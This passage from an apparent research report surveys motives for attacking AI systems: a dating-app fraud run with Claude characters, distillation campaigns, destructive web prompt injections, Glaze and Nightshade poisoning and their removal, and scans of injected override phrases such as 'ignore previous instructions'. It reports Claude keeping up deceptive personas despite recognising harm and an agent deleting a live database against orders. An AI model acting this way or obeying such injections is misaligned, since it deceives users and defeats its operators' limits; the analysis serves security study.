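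A network of more than 20 dating apps relied on this last approach. The studio in China that ran it told customers that they were talking to real people, but about three-quarters of the profiles were characters played by Claude. In two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these characters talked to at least 25,000 people. The scheme succeeded without what most people would call a jailbreak. The instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-playing service, and no single exchange revealed the fraud. In a few of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, Claude's reasoning identified the harm, but its replies stayed in character.

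Anthropic faced a similar problem when state-supported researchers used Claude to study or redesign toxins, work that might have led to medicines or weapons. The company's biological safety classifier let most of these requests through by design, because it is meant to stop novices from making known weapons and cannot detect an expert's intent. Anthropic eventually banned the accounts for using Claude from regions where it isn't available.

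Criminals can also buy AI tools advertised as unrestricted. Rapid7, a security company, found little independent evidence of what some of these products can do. The name of one, WormGPT, stayed in use after its creator shut down the original tool in August 2023. Sophos, another security company, has seen more advertisements for AI specialists on underground forums since January 2026. Both findings suggest criminal demand for AI, but criminals who need to hire prompt writers may be finding the technology harder to use than they expected.

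The cases that AI developers report are probably not representative. Anthropic says it selected the most notable and novel activity it found, so its cases mostly leave out unsuccessful amateurs. It argues that AI made attackers faster and let them work on a larger scale, which is plausible given how much of the work the agents did. But it could not observe the same groups working without AI, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

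### Copying a rival's model

A company can save time and money by training its model on the answers of a competitor's model. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US congressional committee in February 2026 that employees of the Chinese developer DeepSeek had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions to collect such answers. Google complained of a campaign that had sent Gemini over 100,000 requests. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which followed on 23 February, named three companies and gave much larger figures. In the table below, an exchange is one prompt and its answer.

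| Accuser and date | Accused | Alleged scale |
|---|---|---|
| Google, February 2026 | Not named | Over 100,000 requests |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 exchanges |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Moonshot | Over 3.4 million exchanges |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | MiniMax | Over 13 million exchanges |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Alibaba | Nearly 29 million exchanges, April to June |
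| Anthropic, September 2026 | Alibaba | Over 151 million exchanges, May to July |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Moonshot | Almost 300,000 customer requests relayed in ten days |

The three campaigns in Anthropic's February post used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which averaged under 700 exchanges each. That number would not be unusual for one busy customer. Anthropic says it detected the accounts by their coordinated timing and their repeated requests for the same narrow skills.

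The June figure for Alibaba comes from a letter to US senators, reported in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026). The September figure is about five times as high, although the two periods overlap. At the campaign's peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, the extra 122 million would have taken about six weeks. Either Alibaba kept close to that pace for much of the summer, or Anthropic later attributed more of the earlier traffic to it.

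Anthropic relied on network addresses, payment patterns, technical data attached to the requests and reports from other firms to identify the companies. Some of that data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model, the accounts it linked to MiniMax moved nearly half their traffic to that model within a day. These are reasonable grounds for suspicion, but Anthropic's February post summarises the records without publishing them, so readers have to trust its analysis.

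In September, Anthropic accused Moonshot of secretly forwarding some of its customers' questions to Claude, presenting the answers as if they came from its Kimi model, and keeping some of the exchanges for training. If that is true, Moonshot gained training data and also used a competitor's product to serve its customers. Some of the questions contained sensitive information that the customers had never agreed to send to Anthropic.

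The US government has supported the companies. ASIS reports that an April 2026 White House memo alleged a deliberate, industrial-scale campaign by China. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that on 8 September three US agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies traced the campaigns back to at least late 2024 and thought the Chinese government was probably aware of them. That is a weaker claim than saying the government directed them, and all six named companies had an obvious commercial motive of their own.

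The accused companies have said little. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly when TechInformed covered the February claims. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) reports that Alibaba did not answer a request for comment in June from the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told the newspaper that the Americans were trying to "kick away the ladder".

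China's Ministry of Commerce replied to the agencies the day after their warning. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, quote a spokesperson who called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies use too. The ministry did not address the false accounts, but it promised countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies.

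In July, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that outside researchers saw no evidence for US claims that Moonshot had distilled American models to make Kimi K3, and that some praised the model's technical innovations. *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation* (Constantin, 2026) reported that even OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell.

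On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of distilling its models (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). Qué!'s *OpenAI acusa a Kimi de destilación* (2026) dates the copying to July and reports that the chip maker Nvidia called it "competition". Moonshot's Kimi K3 was already public by 22 July, so copying that month came too late to explain much of its quality, though earlier copying might have contributed.

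### Theft or competition?

Fortune (2026) describes the dispute as being about where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins. The accusers have the stronger case on access. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and it says the proxy services that evaded this ban used false identities, stolen cards and other customers' keys. Paying with a stolen card is fraud regardless of how the buyer uses Claude's answers.

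They have a weaker case against distillation itself, which the US agencies and Anthropic both accept as a legitimate technique. If a company paid for an account under its real name and trained on the answers, the main complaint would be that it had broken the terms of service. AI developers are also poorly placed to argue that nobody should train on other people's work without permission. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* mocks them for complaining about data theft.

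The accusers also have policy goals. Anthropic supports limits on the export of advanced chips to China, and it argued in its February post that the copying strengthened the case for them. If much of the progress in Chinese models comes from copying American ones, as Anthropic claims, their success does not show that the limits have failed. That argument may be right, but it gives Anthropic a reason to emphasise how much the copying helped.

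If Anthropic's account is correct, the attackers collected many of Claude's answers. Anthropic says that Alibaba used them to help train versions 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 of its Qwen model. Anthropic also says that, in its own experiments, a smaller number of exchanges produced significant gains. Nobody outside Alibaba can compare these models with versions trained without Claude's answers, so the benefit to Qwen is unknown.

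### Sabotage

There is little evidence of attackers who only want to cause damage. Unit 42 found one page that tells agents to delete their database and another that tries to make them erase every file on a computer and crash it. Sewani found a deletion command in plain view on a third. Neither source identified a victim. Unit 42 rates its two pages "critical" based on the harm they would cause if an agent obeyed, but it has no evidence that any agent did. The page that tries to erase files also tells AI systems to stop scraping, so its author may have wanted to protect the site.

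Poisoned software is a more plausible route for a saboteur. Programmers build software from packages, often from public collections such as npm, so one malicious package can reach many companies. Infosecurity Magazine reported in December 2025 on malware in an npm package that manipulates AI detection, and in February 2026 on a self-spreading program that targeted developers through npm and AI tools. Both cases concern the software around AI models, and neither is evidence that someone corrupted a model's training or weights.

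Researchers have shown that poisoning a model is possible, but Unit 42, Zscaler, Proofpoint and Sewani describe no case of a criminal or a state poisoning a commercial model. The two espionage operations in Anthropic's report mainly collected information. The Russian group stole the development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days taking it apart. Detailed knowledge of such a system would help someone design images that mislead the drone or build a better drone, but Anthropic reports no attempt to mislead one.

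Some attacks may have gone unnoticed or undisclosed, because a backdoor does nothing until its trigger appears and a company that finds one has good reason to keep quiet. But state hackers who can already reach a company's servers do not need a backdoor. They can delete the model, and investigators would probably record that as an ordinary computer intrusion.

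## Who attacks AI systems to protect their own work or privacy?

Some people attack AI systems that they never chose to deal with. An illustrator may find that a model can imitate her style, a website owner may get heavy traffic from crawlers despite asking their operators to stay away, and a passer-by may object to a camera that recognises faces. They can seldom negotiate with the system's owner, but they control some of the system's input, such as a picture, a web page or their own appearance.

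### What artists object to

One Reddit user trained an image generator to copy the style of the American illustrator Hollie Mengert and published the model for anyone to use. Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023) report in *Glaze* that this kind of copying, called style mimicry, needs about 20 pictures and less than 20 minutes on a cheap graphics card. They surveyed 1,207 people, nearly all professional or part-time artists. Of those who posted their work online, 53% had removed some of it or expected to, although many of them thought this would hurt their careers. Most participants also objected to companies collecting art without permission or payment, and one would have had "no problem" with AI art if artists were asked and paid.

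Artists also have motives other than lost income. *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026) reports interviews with 15 queer artists in the United States who opposed generative AI, only one of whom made a living mainly from art.

### How Glaze disguises a style

Shan and colleagues at the University of Chicago built Glaze for artists who want to keep showing their work. It relies on the fact that an image generator learns from a list of numbers describing each picture's content and style, rather than directly from pixels. A part of the generator called a feature extractor, Φ, produces this list. Glaze alters a picture *x* in three steps.

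1. The software compares the artist's work with a large set of known styles and picks a target style *T* at random from those that are moderately far away.
2. An existing model redraws the picture in that style. A mountain stays a mountain, but it may now look like a Van Gogh. Call this version Ω(*x*, *T*).
3. The software looks for a small change *δ* that gives the original picture nearly the same features as the redrawn one:

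minimise over *δ* the distance between Φ(*x* + *δ*) and Φ(Ω(*x*, *T*)), while the visible size of *δ* stays below a limit *p*.

In the second step, the two pictures show the same subject and differ mainly in style, so the software concentrates its small visible changes on style. The artist then posts the altered picture, *x* + *δ*. A forger who trains a model on such pictures teaches it to connect the artist's name with a blend of her style and the target style.

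In the original tests, artists judged that Glaze had protected four living artists from imitation by the image generator Stable Diffusion about 94% of the time. Without Glaze, they judged only about 5% of the imitations to be failures. When an artist had applied Glaze to only a quarter of the pictures that the forger collected, 87% of the judges still rated the protection a success. The success rate also stayed above 85% against the several countermeasures that the team tried.

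### How Nightshade teaches the wrong concept

Glaze interferes with one forger's copy of a model. Nightshade, a poisoning tool from the same group, is meant to damage the main model for everyone who uses it. The *Nightshade* paper (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) describes how an attacker can make a model draw cats when a user asks for dogs.

The attacker starts with photographs of dogs whose captions are clearly about dogs, then has an image generator produce typical pictures of cats. The software alters each photograph slightly so that its features are close to those of one of the cats. People still see a dog, and the caption is still correct, so a check for mismatched captions often misses the change. Because the generated cats resemble one another, the poisoned pictures all push the model in the same direction, while ordinary photographs vary, so their effects partly cancel out.

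Adding 100 poisoned pictures of a concept to the training data made a version of Stable Diffusion draw the wrong thing about 85% of the time when asked for that concept. The poisoning also affected closely related words, so a user could not avoid the problem by asking for a puppy instead of a dog. When the researchers poisoned 250 concepts with 100 pictures each, the model's overall scores fell below those of an image generator from 2017.

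These numbers are less alarming for developers than they sound, because poisoned pictures made up a large share of the relevant new data. The team was updating a finished model with 100,000 new pictures. It found that about 0.1% of captions in a common training set mention dogs, which would mean roughly 100 clean dog pictures in the update. About half of the new dog pictures were therefore poisoned. The attack on 250 concepts used 25,000 poisoned pictures alongside 100,000 clean ones.

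When the team trained a model from scratch, the number of poisoned pictures needed grew in proportion to the number of clean pictures related to the concept, staying at about 2% of it. The common training set contains about 600 million pictures, about 624,000 of them related to dragons. If the 2% rule holds at that size, artists would need to get about 12,500 poisoned pictures of dragons into it. Souly and colleagues found no such growth in language models, probably because clean text hardly ever contained their trigger, whereas Nightshade has to counteract the effect of all the clean pictures of dragons.

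Artists downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in its first five days. University of Cambridge's *AI art protection tools still leave creators at risk, researchers say* (2025) reports that downloads of Glaze and Nightshade had reached almost nine million by June 2025. These counts indicate how many people wanted protection, but they don't measure how many altered pictures reached a training set. The two tools also have different purposes, and Glaze Project's *Download Nightshade* (2024) advises artists whose style someone might copy not to post pictures treated with Nightshade alone.

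### Removing the protection

In June 2024, Hönig, Rando and colleagues reported in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* that forgers could use ordinary software to get past Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth. Their best method added random noise to a protected picture, then ran it through a program that enlarges images and cleans up noise. The program removed much of the protection along with the noise.

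The team imitated ten artists, five historical and five living, and asked online workers to compare each imitation based on protected art with one based on unprotected art. If the protection made no difference, the workers should choose the imitation based on protected art half the time. When the protected art had been cleaned, they chose it more than 40% of the time for the median artist with each protection tool. Even without cleaning, they preferred 30% of the imitations based on Glaze-protected art. The original Glaze results implied at most 10%. Hönig and colleagues probably found a higher rate because they used a slightly different training program. The workers were not professional artists, who might have noticed more faults, but many of an artist's customers are not professionals either.

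The Chicago group released Glaze 2.1 in response. The Glaze Project said that the new version protected pictures better than earlier ones and that the attack's effect varied a good deal between artists. But artists have to choose a protection before publishing, and an update cannot protect a picture that somebody has already downloaded. A forger can keep the file and wait for a better way to remove the protection.

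Later removal tools learned from examples. Anyone with a copy of Glaze can run pictures through it and train a model on the versions before and after. *BridgePure* (2024) describes a test of this idea on Glaze 2.1 at its high-protection setting, with paintings by one artist. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that Glaze leaves regular patterns that recur from picture to picture, which helps the forger. The University of Cambridge reported that LightShed, a removal tool from 2025, identified pictures treated with Nightshade with 99.98% accuracy and then removed the changes.

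By 2026, a forger hardly needed a special tool to get past these protections. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need* (Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) reports that general image models, given a request such as "Denoise the image", weakened or removed all six kinds of protection tested, including Mist. In one small comparison using photographs of cats, viewers thought that imitations based on pictures cleaned by an OpenAI model usually fitted the subject better than those based on unprotected pictures. The team did not test Glaze or Nightshade, but both depend on the same sort of faint change to the picture.

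Artists may at least get better warnings when their work is poorly protected. *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?* (Kang, Park and colleagues, 2026) found in November that the same protection setting works far better on some artworks than on others. Its method predicts the protection from a short trial, picks the least visible setting that should be enough, and warns the artist if no setting will be. This addresses a complaint by Hönig and colleagues that artists could not check how vulnerable they were. A forger who cleans the picture first may still defeat the recommended setting.

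A determined forger with 20 pictures therefore has the advantage, but a company that collects billions would find it expensive to clean them all. It could discard the ones that look poisoned, but then it would no longer train on the artist's work, which is what she wanted. In the Nightshade paper, Shan and colleagues count this as a success and call it a "do-not-train" filter.

### Telling crawlers to leave

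For decades, website owners have been able to use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers which parts of a site they may visit. Compliance is up to each crawler's operator. Large AI companies have promised to respect the file, but smaller ones have little reason to, and owners have no reliable way to check whether a company complies. VentureBeat's *Nightshade the free tool that poisons AI models is now available* quotes the Chicago group's complaint that developers can ignore such requests "with zero consequences".

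Some website owners now write to the AI directly. On one page collected by Khodayari and colleagues, the owner begins with "LLM SCRAPERS, GET LOST" and orders the AI to stop work. Another owner declares that any company that trains on the site gives up all its intellectual property to the public.

Such messages seldom work. Khodayari and colleagues gave 13 models 100 pages with hidden instructions, each in four formats, and asked for a summary. By their counts, the models followed the hidden instruction in 81 of 5,200 trials, or about 1.6%. Small models did so 8% of the time when they received the page as plain text. When models received the server's whole response, including its headers, the rate was 0.2%. Many owners put their message in a header, where it is unlikely to work, because software that extracts only the text discards the header before any model can read it. A crawler that gathers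 training data usually just saves the page, so there may be no model to follow the instruction.

### Hidden questions and endless pages

A hidden instruction can also expose an automated visitor. One job advertisement told AI assistants to begin any application with "I AM A BOT" and asked human readers to ignore the rule. Conference organisers caught reviewers using AI with similar instructions. A more elaborate version tells the visitor to open a certain address and supply the name of its model and the sum of two numbers. An ordinary crawler might follow the link, but only a program that understood the instruction would send the right sum. A bot that ignores the instruction goes undetected, so these tests cannot prove that a visitor is human.

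Other owners try to waste the crawler's time. Nepenthes, a free program released in January 2025, produces an endless maze of pages, each with links to more, and sends them slowly. Owners can also have it fill the pages with nonsense, hoping that some will end up in training data. Two months later, Cloudflare, a company that protects websites from unwanted traffic, introduced a milder trap called AI Labyrinth. It leads suspicious crawlers into generated pages of true but irrelevant facts, to avoid spreading misinformation.

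A crawler's operator can escape the maze by limiting how many pages the crawler takes from one site. If each page takes ten seconds to arrive, a crawler that reads one at a time will collect 8,640 a day, but the delay may barely slow a large crawler, which visits thousands of other sites in the meantime. The site's owner also risks trapping search engines and disappearing from their results. The owner can avoid this by forbidding the maze in robots.txt, so that only crawlers that ignore the file enter it.

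### Hiding from face recognition

The Chicago group worked on faces before art. Its 2020 tool, Fawkes, altered a person's photographs before they went online so that a recognition system trained on them would learn the wrong features. Fawkes has the same weakness as Glaze, because people cannot change their photographs once a company has copied them. Hönig and colleagues cite a 2021 paper that had already rejected such tools for this reason. In the Glaze paper, Shan and colleagues acknowledge that countermeasures have succeeded against these tools.

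Faces are also harder to protect than an artist's style because one clear match is enough to identify someone. A face-search service compares a new photograph with each stored one, so a person who alters 19 photographs of themselves may still be identified from a twentieth that a friend posted. A forger's model blends all the pictures it learns from, so a few altered ones can spoil the result.

Other tools try to stop people from turning a portrait into a deepfake. Pleimling and colleagues tested one of these tools by using models to remove its protection. The best ordinary model they tried removed enough for software to match the recovered face to the right person 78% of the time. They then rebuilt the protection to resist a similar model, but the new version still failed on 83% of a small set of pictures.

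Make-up and clothing can work against live cameras, at least in theory. In 2010, the artist Adam Harvey designed make-up and hairstyles that hid a face from a common detector, which looked for typical patterns of light and dark. Newer detectors work differently, so the same designs may no longer hide a face and may attract people's attention. In 2016, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University printed glasses frames that made software misidentify the wearer as someone else, but they designed the frames for particular wearers and systems and tested them indoors. Patterned clothing is even harder to make work because folds in the fabric distort the pattern.

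The wearer also has to avoid recognition repeatedly. If a design hides a face in 90% of video frames, and the frames are independent, it will hide the face in all of 30 frames only about 4% of the time. Neighbouring frames are similar, so the real odds are better. But few people can find out which software a street camera uses or test a design on it first.

### Are these attacks legitimate?

Researchers disagree about whom to call the attacker. The Nightshade paper calls the person who poisons pictures the attacker, while Pleimling and colleagues call a person who protects pictures the defender and themselves the attackers. Both uses make sense technically, but they don't establish who is in the right.

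Calling a system "robust" can obscure a similar problem. If engineers train a face recogniser to identify people in disguise, a bank can use it to stop fraud, but a police state can also use it to find protesters. Research on removing art protection can do obvious harm too, and most of the artists whom Hönig and colleagues approached were reluctant to help with it. The team replied that a false sense of security may lead artists to publish work they would otherwise hold back. That seems the better argument, since the team's methods mostly used software that forgers already had.

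The argument for resistance is that artists have few alternatives. Lawsuits are slow, and developers can ignore an artist's refusal, possibly without the artist ever finding out. AI companies answer that training on public work is necessary and, in the United States, lawful as fair use. Even if they are right about the law, that would not oblige artists to publish pictures in a form convenient for the companies.

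Glaze and Nightshade differ importantly in whom they can harm. Glaze mostly affects someone who trains a model on one artist's work. Nightshade could spoil the pictures a model generates for all its users, including people who had no part in collecting the data. It could also harm a developer who respects artists' refusals to let their work be used for training, if a fan reposts an altered picture on a site that permits crawling.

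Disabled people may bear some of the harm. A blind person who asks an AI to summarise a page, the task Khodayari and colleagues tested, may get random numbers instead of the text. Someone who cannot type easily and uses an assistant to fill in a job application may be rejected as a bot. A cruder form of poisoning, which puts false descriptions on pictures, causes a related problem that Shan and colleagues overlooked. They reasoned that normal visitors would see the descriptions only if a picture failed to load, but screen readers read them aloud to blind people. Nightshade avoids this because its captions remain true.

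Anyone can use these tools, whatever their motives. A shoplifter can wear the same glasses as a protester, and a company can poison pictures to damage a competitor's model. The law may not clearly distinguish these cases. Many countries make it a crime to deliberately damage another person's computer system. An artist could argue that she only altered her own picture and that the developer took it without permission, but a prosecutor could reply that she released it hoping a developer would take it. She would still have a much stronger defence than a site owner whose page contains instructions for a visiting AI agent to erase its user's files.

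## How common is each motive in practice?

All seven motives for attacking AI systems have at least a few known or suspected cases, but the cases that reach the news are a poor guide to how common each motive is. Most attacks happen in private chats, mailboxes and company networks that outsiders cannot search. Outsiders can search public web pages, and in 2026 Khodayari and colleagues, Google and Unit 42 each published a scan of such pages for instructions written for AI systems. These three scans come closest to a census of motives.

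### The largest scan

Khodayari and colleagues searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions" and variations on it. That half contained 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts. They also looked for similar phrases in Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines. About half of the 31,206 matches were real injections. The same phrases also occur in tutorials, documentation and news articles about prompt injection.

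These instructions are rare on the ordinary web. Common Crawl yielded 12,075 of them on 285 hosts, or about one host in 87,000. Censys and Shodan brought the total to 15,387 injections on 2,042 hosts. An injection could have several labels, so the percentages below add up to more than 100.

| Apparent objective | Injections | Share of injections | Hosts | Share of hosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI | 8,894 | 58% | 1,864 | 91% |
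| Protecting data | 4,093 | 27% | 1,795 | 88% |
| Identifying bots | 3,096 | 20% | 245 | 12% |
| Overriding instructions for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 17% | 121 | 6% |
| Improving a reputation | 1,521 | 10% | 139 | 7% |
| Stealing data | 13 | 0.1% | 10 | 0.5% |

Nearly all the disruption, 8,469 cases, consisted of requests for garbage such as random numbers. Only 157 cases, on 24 hosts, contained commands of the kind that could delete a database. Attackers attempted theft only 13 times, asking for the system prompt in nine cases and for other secrets in four.

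Protection is a much more common motive. Between 4,093 and 7,189 injections (27% to 47% of the total) had the data-protection label, the bot-identification label, or both. The exact number is uncertain because some injections may have had both labels. These figures don't include any disruption that was also meant to protect something.

### Is the disruption an attack or a defence?

The hosts that tried to disrupt AI systems and the hosts that tried to protect data cannot be separate groups. Together they would come to 3,659 hosts, but the scan found only 2,042. The number of hosts with both labels is therefore at least

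1,864 + 1,795 − 2,042 = 1,617.

At least 87% of the hosts with disruptive instructions also had protective ones. Khodayari and colleagues classify disruption as offensive, but on many of these hosts it may be defensive, as it was for the novelist who answered scrapers with random numbers.

This overlap does not prove that the same instruction had both labels, because a host can contain several instructions. But the most widespread wording, an order to return a fixed string indefinitely, appeared 1,023 times on 1,018 hosts, or about once per host. If a host in both groups has only one instruction, that instruction must have both labels.

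That wording is also a reason not to count the study's 2,042 hosts as 2,042 people. It appeared on half of them, almost the same number as the 1,017 that used a header called X-LLM. A single hosting company or piece of software may have added the wording to all of those hosts, in which case half of the 2,042 reflect one decision.

The overlap also depends heavily on Censys and Shodan, which contributed 1,757 of the 2,042 hosts. They scan machines directly, including servers that no web page links to, and the team retrieved only results that matched its phrases. For the 285 hosts in Common Crawl, we can tell from the published totals only that at least 107 had a disruptive instruction and at least 38 had a protective one, and these two groups may not overlap at all. Much of the disruption on the servers that Censys and Shodan found was therefore probably defensive, but the evidence for ordinary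 websites is weaker.

Other details fit the idea that site owners are mostly looking after their own interests. In the Common Crawl data, site operators had supplied 81% of the injections. Another 18% were in material that others had posted on the site, such as job advertisements, and fewer than 2% were in comments and similar user contributions, where a vandal could most easily add one. Injections also tend to stay up, and 66% of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier already contained one then. This is some evidence against theft, because a thief would probably change the page more often, but it doesn't rule out jokes that someone added and forgot about.

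### How often models obeyed

The scan counted attempts, and most attempts seem to fail. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials with 13 models and found that success depended strongly on the format in which the model received the page.

| Format | Model followed the instruction | Trial ended in an error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot of the page in a browser | 1.1% | 3.5% |
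| HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Full server response | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Small models followed 8% of the instructions in plain text, which raised the average; the other groups of models followed between 2.4% and 3.4%. Some pages were too long for some models to read, which explains only part of the apparent resistance to instructions in HTML. Leaving out the failed trials raises the HTML rate only from 1.1% to about 1.4%, still well below the plain-text rate. A better explanation is that the HTML contains signs that someone hid the instruction, and conversion to plain text removes them.

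The closed-source models followed 0.6% of the instructions across all formats and pointed out the injection in a quarter of their trials. In six trials, a model identified the instruction but followed it anyway, for example by switching to German.

The team tested 100 wordings, regardless of how common each was on the web, and did not report how often attacks succeeded for each objective. It also asked only for summaries. Harmless aims may be easier to achieve than criminal ones, because a prankster needs only one silly summary, while a thief usually needs an agent to take several steps.

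### Google's pranks and a 32% rise

Google also searched several monthly editions of Common Crawl, each with 2 to 3 billion pages, for prompt injections. Most of the passages its first filter flagged were educational. The real injections were mainly pranks, guidance for AI summaries, promotion and attempts to deter AI agents, with a few attempts at theft and some destructive commands.

Some deterrents went beyond polite requests. One sent AI readers to a page that never finished loading, and SecurityWeek's *Malicious AI Prompt Injection Attacks Increasing, but Sophistication Still Low* describes others that told the AI the site's content was dangerous. The attempts at theft included telling the AI to collect passwords and email them to a given address. Google judged that the example it published was a site author's experiment. It also found no significant use of the advanced methods for stealing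 data that researchers published in 2025.

When Google repeated the search on later editions, the number of malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. If that pace continued, the number would triple in a year. But Google published no absolute numbers, so the rise could have been from 25 cases to 33, or from 2,500 to 3,300. If the cases were independent, chance could easily explain the smaller rise, because the difference between two such counts typically varies by seven or eight, but it could not explain the larger one.

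The number of injections found also depends on the size of the archive. An edition with 3 billion pages should contain 50% more injections than one with 2 billion, even if nobody's behaviour has changed. Google does not mention adjusting for this in its account. The increase may well be real, particularly as agents become more worthwhile targets, but the published figure is weak evidence for it.

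It is also unclear how organised the authors are. Help Net Security reports that neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, though Forcepoint thought that identical wording on several sites pointed to organised tools. Khodayari and colleagues found even more repetition, with 54 templates covering 95% of their cases. But people also copy jokes and advice from one another, so it's impossible to tell from shared wording alone whether text came from a criminal's toolkit or a popular blog post.

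### Unit 42's more criminal mix

Unit 42 drew its cases from telemetry, the data a security company gathers through its own monitoring. Instructions to produce irrelevant output were the largest group, at 28.6%, followed by destruction of data at 14.2%. Attempts to restrict an AI's access to a page and attempts to push malicious sites up the rankings each made up 8.1%, and unauthorised transactions made up 6.2%.

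Unit 42 puts attempts to get past AI content moderation at 9.5% in its text but 5.5% in the description of its chart. The higher figure is probably correct. The percentages in the description add up to only 95.5%, but using 9.5% for moderation brings the total to 99.5%, and rounding could explain the rest. The text also ranks these attempts third, while 5.5% would put them sixth.

With that correction, moderation bypass, promotion of malicious sites and unauthorised transactions together account for 23.8% of the cases. Unit 42 puts all three in its class for financial gain, scams and similar malicious content. By this count, the share of instructions with a probable criminal purpose is much larger than in the other two scans. Unit 42 does not give the number of cases behind its percentages, so the size of the problem remains unknown.

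### Why the shares differ

The difference is largest for destructive commands, which make up 14.2% of Unit 42's cases but about 1% of those in the largest scan, even allowing for slightly different definitions.

The scans covered different places. Unit 42 found 37.8% of its instructions visible on the page. Khodayari and colleagues could confirm only 236 visible instructions, or 1.5% of their total. Counting every instruction that had vanished or that they could not check as visible would raise the share to about 12%. More than half of their cases were in HTTP headers, which Unit 42's breakdown does not list among the main hiding places. A sample full of server headers will contain many messages from site operators, while a company that monitors the web for threats will presumably find more scams.

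Keyword filters also influence the results. Khodayari and colleagues found that 99% of the injections tried to replace the AI's current task, but they had searched for phrases that do this, such as "ignore previous instructions". Their method misses many instructions in other languages, text inside pictures and any manipulation that contains no instruction. It would have missed the hot-dog article that fooled two chatbots, because the article only made false claims. The scans therefore probably undercount sellers and propagandists, who can often get what they want with ordinary-looking prose.

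The teams also sorted similar material into different categories. Unlike Unit 42, Khodayari and colleagues had no category for payments. They also had none for pranks, so a joke could count as disruption or as an override with no clear purpose. One wording that asked for a story about a given subject appeared 1,463 times on just two hosts, for reasons that are hard to guess.

The results also depend on whether a researcher counts instructions, pages or hosts. Five of the ten most common wordings in the largest scan appeared on only one or two hosts each, and together accounted for 4,274 injections, more than a quarter of the total. One of those hosts had 541 copies of a demand to treat its pages as the authoritative source on a subject, equal to more than a third of all the reputation cases. Counting by host counts such a site only once, but overstates a header that one operator copied to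 a thousand servers.

Unit 42 found more than one injection on about 24% of the pages in its sample. The advertisement with 24 hidden attempts to fool an AI reviewer could count as one case or 24, depending on whether researchers count pages or injections. In a small sample, that choice could change the ranking of motives.

Despite these differences, nonsense is common in all three scans, and data theft is not a leading category in any of them. On the public web, protection and mischief seem to be more common than theft, with self-promotion somewhere in between. The scans disagree too much to support exact percentages, especially for scams.

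### What incident databases count

Incident databases record harm, so they leave out attempts that had no effect, such as a hidden joke that no AI obeyed. The best known, the AI Incident Database, collects reports of actual or narrowly avoided harm in which an AI system is alleged to have played a part. By March 2026 it contained 1,366 incidents, based on 5,499 reports, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026).

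The database sorts 988 of its incidents using a scheme from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It puts 283 under malicious actors and misuse, and 76 under privacy and security. Attacks on AI systems belong in the privacy and security category, which also includes accidental leaks, so they probably make up less than 8% of the total. However, the sorting is automatic, and an attack like the one on Tay could end up under toxic content.

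The category "malicious actors" is misleading as a count of attacks on AI. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which covers more of the same database, attributes 35% of all incidents and 57% of those from 2025 to malicious actors. But 329 of the 426 incidents in this category were fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. In most of these, someone used AI to deceive people, for example with a fake video, and the AI worked as intended.

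*RiskNet* (2026), a collection of incidents from the news, classifies 9.09% of them as security flaws in AI systems or attacks on them. Adding the 5.92% that concern breaches of privacy gives about 15%, roughly twice the corresponding share in the AI Incident Database. Both shares depend on what journalists find interesting and on how many other kinds of AI failure they report, so neither measures how often people attack AI. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) classified 133 incidents from the AI Incident Database and found that unreliable output and bias were the most common problems.

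### Agents that did damage without an attacker

AI agents have made it easier to cause harm by accident. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, collected 253 reports of incidents involving agents, first published between January 2025 and October 2026. They found real-world harm in 72 of the incidents that met their criteria, and 62 of those 72 had no attacker. Typically, the agent was doing its job and missed an ordinary hazard. For instance, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database while the customer had forbidden changes.

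At most ten of the 72 harmful incidents involved an attacker. The team rebuilt 96 of the reported incidents offline and tested five current models on them. All five models caused more harm in the rebuilt incidents without an attacker than in those with prompt injection.

Wang and colleagues also checked the reports against more detailed sources, such as a company's own investigation. They corrected details in 76 of the 253 records, usually a number, a date or the name of a model, and found that the sources contradicted two records. In one of these, an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television programme, according to a headline, but the broadcaster blamed human error.

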